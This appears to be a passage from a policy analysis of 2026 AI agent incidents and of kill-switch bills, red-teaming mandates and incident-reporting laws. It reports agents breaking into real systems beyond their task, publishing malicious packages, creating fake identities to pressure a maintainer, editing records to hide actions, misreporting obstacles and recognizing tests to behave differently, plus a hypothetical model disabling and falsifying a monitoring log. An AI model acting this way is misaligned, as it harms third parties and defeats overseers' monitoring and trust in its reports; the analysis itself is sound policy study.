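The exclusion was probably sensible originally. Testers try to make models misbehave, and a law that treated it as an emergency each time they succeeded would discourage testing. The exclusion became a defect when the sponsors presented the bill as a response to a test that had gone wrong. They could have known this was a problem, because OpenAI had already said publicly that the breach happened during an internal evaluation.

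Some rival explanations fit this case better than others. A search for remedies near the symptom can't explain why the bill exists, since it was drafted before the public knew of any symptom, although it may explain why a kill switch seemed the natural answer to "rogue" agents. Deliberate reuse of an imperfect tool would be a more convincing explanation if the sponsors had admitted the tool's limits, but their statement does not mention the exclusion. Interest politics is harder to rule out. The same statement lists as supporters several groups that campaign on AI risk, and they may have wanted a shutdown law whatever the occasion. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". This praise doesn't fit a bill presented as a response to a breach, and would make more sense if the group had written it earlier.

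### Evidence against the garbage-can account

Subramanyam's request remains the clearest case of someone trying to make an instrument fit, since containment was one of the things that had failed.

METR's proposal, which appeared about a week after OpenAI's announcement, also focused on the cause. It called for an investigation into how training had produced the behavior, which was not the central question in any of the bills above. METR has a professional interest in such investigations, but this one closely matched what officials needed to know. The inquiry that followed was narrower. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behavior arose in training and how to correct it, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

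OpenAI's response is further evidence that people adapted their remedies. Besides tightening security, the company promised to monitor its models' written reasoning, change its training and centralize its incident response. Those plans cover both the escape and the behavior that led to it. A developer can do this more easily than a legislature, since it has the records and does not need a majority. Outsiders have not confirmed that the plans work.

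People also argued openly about whether the remedy fit the problem. In Reason's article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer denied that a security breach made a government kill switch the right remedy. He said the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", which would make the breach closer to an accident than to misalignment. METR's findings count against that reading, because the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. Even so, people were comparing the remedy with the problem within a week, although the garbage-can model allows for some of that.

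All of this evidence comes from measures that somebody chose to mention in public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials consider 30 measures, 10 of which fit the breach, and publicly recommend six that fit and four that do not. They have recommended 60% of the measures that fit and only 20% of the rest, so fit mattered a great deal. But anyone who reads only their statements sees ten proposals, four of them poor, and may conclude that the officials were careless.

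There were many unused measures. Broadband Breakfast notes that a bill from April would combine more than 20 earlier AI proposals, including support for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection might have been relevant because staff at OpenAI had seen the message board weeks before the attack, but the statements above do not connect it to the breach. Lawmakers may have considered the idea and rejected it, or they may never have thought of it, and only private records could show which.

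### What happened to the bills

By November 26 neither of the two main bills had become law. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ended. In the garbage-can model's terms, the bill was still a choice that nobody had made, with the problem of escaped agents attached to it.

Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act's authors split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. The rules on frontier AI and the dispute over whether federal law should override state law went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. This partly resembles decision by flight, since the Science Committee could finish its work after a hard problem had gone elsewhere. But the authors moved the problem on purpose, and if the science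 bills solve problems of their own, Cohen and colleagues would have counted the decision as resolution.

Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could return as a single bill for a floor vote in December. Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led an appeal to the House leadership in September (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By late November the sponsors had not settled how the bill would treat state law, and Trahan's planned revision had not appeared. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports, while the revision would keep state laws that protect people better.

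The 1972 simulation may help explain this delay, since a choice in it has to wait until it has enough energy for every problem attached to it. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large AI developers and safety advocates. Those provisions might pass quickly alone, but the same bill also covers the disputed issue of states' powers. If the sponsors move that issue to another bill, the audits could pass. If they drop the audits to save an agreement on state law, the question of misaligned agents will need another bill.

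OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on July 7 resembles oversight more closely than any decision by Congress. The company had dealt with the weakness in the package service, but it did not consider the agents' habit of working together because the leaders in charge did not know its significance. Responders had come across the message board ten days earlier, but the information did not reach those leaders.

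Participants in Congress are changing as well. House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair on November 18, and in January he will join the leadership that sets the agenda for the new majority. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. His new position should help both that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, whether or not they are good responses to the breach. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, so Lieu would have to reintroduce the AI Kill Switch Act and could then remove or rewrite its exclusion for testing.

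## Red-teaming mandates applied to misalignment

Lieu is drafting a bill on testing that would add to existing measures. The EU requires developers to test the most powerful AI models as an adversary would, and the US government offers a voluntary review before release. Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, began as a way to prepare for human enemies. Whether it fits misalignment depends on how far testers have adapted it to cases where the AI system itself causes the trouble and nobody is attacking.

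### From war games to AI models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming back hundreds of years to military and religious settings. By the 1960s the US military used the term "red team" for people who modeled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later borrowed the method to map a system's weaknesses from an attacker's point of view. Some of them insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. A legal mandate could have the same effect, since a developer that must report its findings to a regulator has a reason to keep the exercise narrow.

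The method spread quickly once it reached AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point. In the garbage-can model's terms, people who already had a solution found a new problem for it. The solution fit the problem well at first, because users were trying to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

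The official definition of red-teaming soon widened. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined it as a search for flaws, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks of misuse. That definition covers misalignment, but it doesn't specify which behaviors testers should look for or what should happen when they find one. In practice, red-teaming stayed closer to its older meaning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's work, describes it as imitating real-world attacks on complete systems.

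Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises on models that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found little agreement about how to run one:

- The attackers were handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or other language models. Two exercises went on for six to seven months, while crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick to attacks that worked easily.
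- Success usually meant getting "harmful" behavior of any kind out of the model. Fewer testers had a specific danger in mind, such as a risk to national security.
- In three of the six cases, the public saw examples of what had gone wrong. One developer released a full set of 38,961 attacks.
- All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

A company's own testers have conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to block one. Feffer and colleagues argue that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries comes close to "security theater". Their criticism matches one sign of attachment without fit, which is that advocates offer the same instrument for different problems. They still did not want to abandon red-teaming, because in every case it had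 revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

Research on the subject had a similar slant. Of the 104 papers in their survey, 69 dealt with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 with risks that nearly everyone recognizes, such as leaks of private data. Much of this work is about what a tester can make a model say, which is a different kind of problem from an agent breaking into a server on its own initiative.

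### What governments ask for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing only for systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Together these texts come close to requiring tests for misalignment, but they leave a gap for less dramatic misbehavior. For example, an agent that falsely tells a user it has finished a job is misaligned, but nobody has lost control of it, and a provider could reasonably argue that the false report is not a systemic risk.

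American states such as California and New York have also begun to pass laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's 2025 statute requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, but leaves the choice of tests largely to them.

The federal route is narrower. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June 2 executive order, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a "voluntary framework", a developer may give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that this part does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing,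 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order, though voluntary in form, builds substantial institutions, including the NSA benchmarks and a period for review before release. Those institutions measure hacking ability, so an obedient model that hacks superbly would be a covered model, but a weaker hacker that deceives its users would not. The order doesn't mention red-teaming or include anything like the 2023 reference to undesirable behavior. These omissions aren't flaws in an order about cybersecurity, which President Trump signed before the July incidents. But if officials offered the same review, unchanged, as their answer to agents that misbehave, they would be attaching a solution to a problem it doesn't fit.

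Critics focused on the order's voluntary nature. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes a letter in which dozens of groups and academics called voluntary commitments "not, by themselves, sufficient". When Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own at the end of July, Trahan said "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" and urged Congress to move the FRONTIER Act, tying the bill to another event. But making the review compulsory would not extend it beyond hacking ability.

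### Two kinds of test

A misuse test checks whether a person can obtain harmful help from a model. A tester might ask the model to write malware, rephrase the request after a refusal, and count the attack as a success if the model complies. A misalignment test checks what a system does unprompted, or when it has no sign that anyone is watching. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job, such as repairing software, without asking it to do anything wrong, and puts an obstacle in its way, perhaps a file it has no permission to open. The agent fails if it gets around the restriction or hides that it could not finish.

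OpenAI runs both kinds of test on the same model. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports automated red-teaming against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. It also reports separate alignment evaluations, in which GPT-6 Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, since a model could refuse every request for malware and still break into a server to finish a job.

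OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, lists the failures its newer tests cover: agents getting around an explicit refusal of permission, concealing obstacles from users, exposing sensitive data, or carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. Unauthorized requests between agents were also part of the Hugging Face breach, so these tests are closer to the event than most of the bills were. Because fixed tests look for failures that researchers already know, OpenAI also adapts red-teaming to misalignment by using AI agents that try to provoke misaligned behavior.

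*GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, rejects broad claims about alignment by OpenAI or Anthropic that rest on scores from everyday tasks. A model may behave well in ordinary office work because the work gives it no reason to misbehave.

The table applies the four questions about fit to the two official schemes and to a developer's own alignment tests. The answers are inferences from the legal texts and from how the tests work.

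| Question | US voluntary review | EU adversarial testing | Developer's own alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the trigger fire? | Only if the model is a strong hacker and the developer volunteers it | Yes, for models with systemic risk, if testers look for misalignment | Whenever the developer chooses |
| Would it yield information about the cause? | Very little, since it measures ability | Some, depending on the test | More, because the developer can compare results with training records |
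| Does it reach the place where the behavior arises? | Partly, since it can include models still in development | Doubtful for models that a company uses only internally | Yes |
| Does its remedy change the cause? | No | Perhaps, since providers must mitigate the risk | Only if the developer changes the training |

Testing is weakest as a remedy. It measures behavior but does not change its cause, so the benefit depends on what the developer does with the result.

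### Models that recognize a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that such awareness increased with further training. The models also took fewer covert actions when they thought someone was evaluating them.

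The trend has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Researchers rely heavily on that reasoning to tell whether a model has noticed a test, so evaluation awareness may become harder to measure.

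A simple calculation shows how this can mislead a regulator. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, r₁ its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and r₂ its rate in the others. Then:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 2.8%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The measured rate nearly halves even though both models would misbehave 10% of the time in ordinary use, assuming they never mistake it for a test.

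Awareness of being tested can also make models behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge a task. Models that frequently did this were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Their experiments suggest that the gap is partly explained by what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model that takes a task for a hacking contest might conclude that the testers want it to ignore the warning.

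Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests still tended to behave better in real use. Such tests can therefore help rank models even when they give the wrong rate of misbehavior for each one. A law could reasonably use them to require that a new model do no worse than the last one. A law that set a maximum rate of misbehavior and relied on a test to enforce it would be harder to justify.

### Tests that caused incidents

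Confusion between tests and reality caused harm outside the laboratory in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that Anthropic began on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

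The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, the internet was in fact open. Each incident involved a different model:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
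- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

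Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had false information and were pursuing the task their testers had set. This argument is fairly persuasive for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on despite evidence that it was attacking a real company. That behavior would probably count as misalignment under the broader definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behavior.

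A similar test went wrong at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between July 25 and July 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff were comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. They tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. To measure the models' full capabilities, they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

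Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, the agents did not break out of their sandbox, because AISI had intentionally given them internet access.

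A mistake in some of the prompts partly caused the misbehavior by leading the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But an agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI does not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Both organizations were testing for hacking ability, mainly a question about misuse, but both also learned something about misalignment that they could easily have missed. Anthropic found its earliest incidents, which dated from April, only after another developer's breach prompted a search. At AISI, nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran, so it was general security monitoring that picked up traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. Because a capture-the-flag score records only whether the agent found the flag, someone also has to examine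 how the agent went about it. A mandate that required only scores would have missed both cases.

A small sample of transcripts may not be enough either. If a behavior occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, an exercise with 122 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of showing the behavior at least once, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. AISI saw such behavior far more often because the rate depends on the model, the task and the access testers allow. A useful mandate would therefore have to specify the conditions of a test as well as its size.

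More testing also creates more chances for accidents of this kind. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were out of bounds. AISI has promised real-time monitoring and will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. A mandate could require such precautions, but simply requiring more testing would not bring them about.

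### A model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that testing can be a suitable response to misalignment. The company had been aiming for an October launch. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says internal tests found the model worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Both faults can occur without a hostile user.

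The tests detected the behavior, and people with the power to act learned of it and kept the model from the public. OpenAI left the cause for later work, saying it would concentrate on making future models safer. The decision broke with the six earlier exercises, none of which had stopped a release. But it was only one decision, made after a summer of embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI might have been less cautious under less scrutiny.

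Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. If the trade-off is real, developers have a commercial reason to tolerate some misalignment, because customers want agents that finish the job. Without an outside standard, the developer decides how much is acceptable.

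No mandate clearly required the tests that led OpenAI to hold back this model. The federal review is voluntary and concerns hacking ability. The EU's duty could have required some testing for loss of control if OpenAI had put the model on the EU market, but Article 55 sets no pass mark for honesty with users or for staying within scope. California's law could hold OpenAI to the tests promised in its published framework, but not to others. Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a standard OpenAI had set itself.

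By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages thezvi quotes from its safety documentation, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The fault may well have been milder in the new model, but outsiders have no common standard for judging whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had relaxed its requirements.

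## Incident reporting applied to misalignment

A developer usually learns of misbehavior in its own model first, and it may be the only party that ever does. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers to report some of this misbehavior to a government. Legislators wrote all three before the summer of 2026, so they had to guess what the first serious incidents would look like. California's law missed the Hugging Face breach, which the state said did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

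### From trigger to action

If any part of a reporting system fails, the other parts achieve little. A trigger defines which events count, and a reporter has to notice such an event, recognize it, and send a report to a recipient by a deadline. Somebody then has to analyze the report, ideally alongside others, and somebody has to act on the analysis. A strict deadline, for example, doesn't help if the trigger leaves out the events that matter.

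Aviation built its best-known reporting system around near misses. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator. Pilots and controllers report voluntarily, NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly.

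Cyber reporting is more about speed. Under the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, organizations in critical sectors must tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. CISA can use one victim's report to warn other potential victims. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

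Incident reporting for misalignment needs to cover both emergencies and near misses. An agent loose on the internet is urgent, like a cyberattack. Near misses matter too because developers train their models in similar ways, so one at one company may be an early sign of trouble at another.

### What counts as an incident

| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
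| California's SB 53 | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorized access to model weights; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same events | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief, with the same 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
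| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; in the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| US cyber law for critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident at a covered organization | 72 hours from a reasonable belief, once the final rule applies | CISA |

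Most of California's triggers for incident reporting require someone to be hurt. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer must report such a risk only after it results in harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

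The deception clause has no such requirement. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 therefore covers some deception during evaluations, because it exempts only those designed to elicit it. A model that misled its developer during a hacking test could trigger the clause, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing of any kind.

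Public descriptions of the law have both understated and overstated what must be reported. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has occurred, and omits deception. A California State Senate press release on the bill listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control as reportable, but the enacted law requires reporting either one only if it causes grave enough harm.

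New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. The 2025 text, on the State Senate's site, covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Either event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be injured. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's SB 53, and the definition of a critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now the same as California's.

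The legislature did better on the deadline. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders got a 72-hour deadline and a duty that begins when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. This makes the law more useful for reporting misalignment, because a developer may suspect for weeks that a model deceived its overseers before having proof.

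The AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49) by its harmful results, and neither deception nor loss of control is on the list. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, adds a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". A model copying out its own weights therefore falls into the same category as a person stealing them, with the same five-day reporting deadline. This is sensible for an initial report, since in either case someone has to find the weights quickly. The later inquiries need to differ, because a company can keep out a thief with better security, but if a model copied out its own weights, the company also has to find out why.

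The addition has an uncertain legal basis because, under the Code's own terms, any definition in the AI Act prevails over the Code's. A provider could therefore argue that a breach without serious harm to property, health or rights is not a serious incident, though that argument would be awkward for a company that had signed the Code.

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

California's harm-based clauses do not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause comes closer to applying, since agents falsified records of some of their own actions and the hacking test was not designed to make them do so. But most of the falsifications were small trials of a trick aimed at the automated scorer, so it is doubtful that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. For the clause to apply, OpenAI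 would also have had to accept that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. A cautious lawyer might have filed a report anyway, since hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack without human direction. If a report had been required, the 15-day reporting period would have run from July 20, when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents, to August 4.

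New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply in July. If it had been in force, the definition would have led to the same doubtful answer, but the deadline would have been July 23.

The text that New York dropped would have fit the event much better, because the agents had acted in ways no user requested and OpenAI's technical controls had failed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the bill would have taken effect 90 days after signing. Hochul signed it in December 2025, so on that timetable the duty would have begun by the end of March 2026, more than three months before the attack. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but its case would have been harder to make.

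OpenAI, which has signed the EU Code, probably had to report the breach to the AI Office by July 25. The breach was a cyberattack, which the Code requires signatories to report within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. OpenAI could have argued that the model responsible for most of the hacking was internal and had never been on the EU market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, also took part. Without the Code, the duty to report is much less certain, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident requires serious harm.

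The US cyber law would make the victim responsible for reporting. If Hugging Face had been a covered organization and the final rule had applied, it would have had to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a substantial incident had occurred. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16, so its report would have been due by July 19 at the latest, a day before OpenAI identified the source. Hugging Face did recognize the kind of attacker, saying in a statement quoted by the California broadcaster KQED that the intrusion matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". It could have described more than 17,000 automated actions to CISA but not explained what in the agents' training had led to them.

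### A deception that harms nobody

Suppose a developer uses a model internally to maintain its computers. The model switches off a monitoring log that slows its work, then writes false entries so that the log looks complete. An engineer discovers this three weeks later. Nobody was testing the model, no data left the company and no one was hurt.

The model deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside any evaluation, so whether SB 53 requires a report depends on whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably doesn't if the log recorded only electricity use. If the log would have shown attempts to copy model weights, the developer should report within 15 days of discovering the deception. The developer makes this judgment itself and has an interest in finding the risk small. New York's law will apply the same test, but will require a report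 within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

The EU Code's glossary defines deception to include efforts to evade oversight, but the Code does not make deception a reason to report. The false log would be at most a near miss, which the Code describes as a serious incident that "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Reports include data on near misses only as patterns connected with an actual serious incident, so the AI Office would not receive a separate report about the log. If the model had also copied out its weights, a report would be due within five days.

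| Rule | Hugging Face breach | False monitoring log |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no report | Report within 15 days if the deception shows enough added risk |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours on the same condition |
| EU Code | Probably a report by July 25 | No separate report |
| US cyber law, once the final rule applies | Perhaps a report, from Hugging Face | No report |

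California's law is better suited to the quiet case, and the EU's Code to the spectacular one. These differences don't result from how much an event reveals about misalignment. The breach revealed a great deal but fell outside California's law because it did too little damage.

SB 53 has another reporting channel that might reveal the false log. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An honest summary could mention the log, but it could also say only that the company had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

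### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows a different weakness. According to the reported dates, OpenAI's AI gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not notify the Australian government until September 10. A hearing followed in October.

The company took at least 10 days, and possibly as many as 40, to give notice after learning of the access. Even 10 days is twice what the EU Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach and more than three times New York's limit. The delay may also have exceeded California's 15 days, depending on which day in August OpenAI found out. These comparisons are hypothetical, because none of the AI rules above lists a foreign government as a recipient. OpenAI could have reported promptly to California or the EU without telling the Australian government.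 SB 53 lets California's officials pass incident reports to the US federal government, but it has no provision for sharing them with the country where the affected computers are.

The longer delay came earlier, between June and August, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten it. Every deadline in these laws runs from when somebody discovers the incident or has reason to believe it occurred. A developer that monitors its agents poorly can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

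### Changing the trigger

Nearly every package of AI measures proposed since the breach includes reporting duties, among them the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and, as Business Standard reported, the national rules that OpenAI requested in September. This is a large-scale case of a solution being attached to a problem, but the California proposals have also changed as the evidence has.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Monitoring is the right thing to require, since a developer cannot report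 what it has not noticed. But the wording describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, and it would not cover the false monitoring log, which involved no third party.

Governor Gavin Newsom's September 18 order was wider. In it, he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reports. On November 18, his expert panel recommended expanding reporting and cutting the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also recommended protecting former employees and contractors who blow the whistle. These were only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

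A shorter deadline would matter much less than a wider trigger. Suppose California had required companies to report any loss of control within 48 hours, and OpenAI had recognized the agents' message board as one when responders found it on June 27. The report would have been due on June 29, 12 days before the attack began. Under the present trigger, a 48-hour deadline would not have required a report at all. Even the wider trigger might have failed, because OpenAI's leaders did not understand at the time what the board meant.

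The argument for a low reporting threshold is that misbehavior rarely leads to disaster. If, to use an invented figure, one deception in 200 led to reportable harm, independently of the others, there would still be a 61% chance after 100 deceptions that no developer had had to file a report. That is a poor result for a law meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 was supposed to help policymakers who must choose between acting too early and acting too late. If the threshold excludes the breach of July 2026, policymakers lose evidence they need for that choice.

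A high threshold is also defensible. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitors flag one in 10,000 as deceptive, a duty to report every flag would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. Many would be false alarms. *Trust but Verify* includes how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make at the start. Hochul's complaint about specificity also has some merit, because an agent does many harmless things that its user did not explicitly request. A better rule might require an immediate report when an agent gets past a security boundary or deceives its overseers about doing so, and periodic totals for minor cases.

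Other critics think reporting is the wrong kind of remedy. The newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that none of the main proposals, including incident reporting, addresses how companies build the isolated environments where they test models. *Mapping AI Policy*, a legal primer, says that reporting responds to harm and does little for people already harmed, though it lets society learn.

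The 2026 incidents suggest that companies can learn from each other's incidents, since OpenAI's public announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own intrusions. A confidential report to an office in Sacramento would have given Anthropic no reason to look, unless the office had passed on a warning. NASA can publish what it learns from aviation reports because it removes the names, but so few companies train the most advanced AI models that any detailed description would make them easy to recognize.

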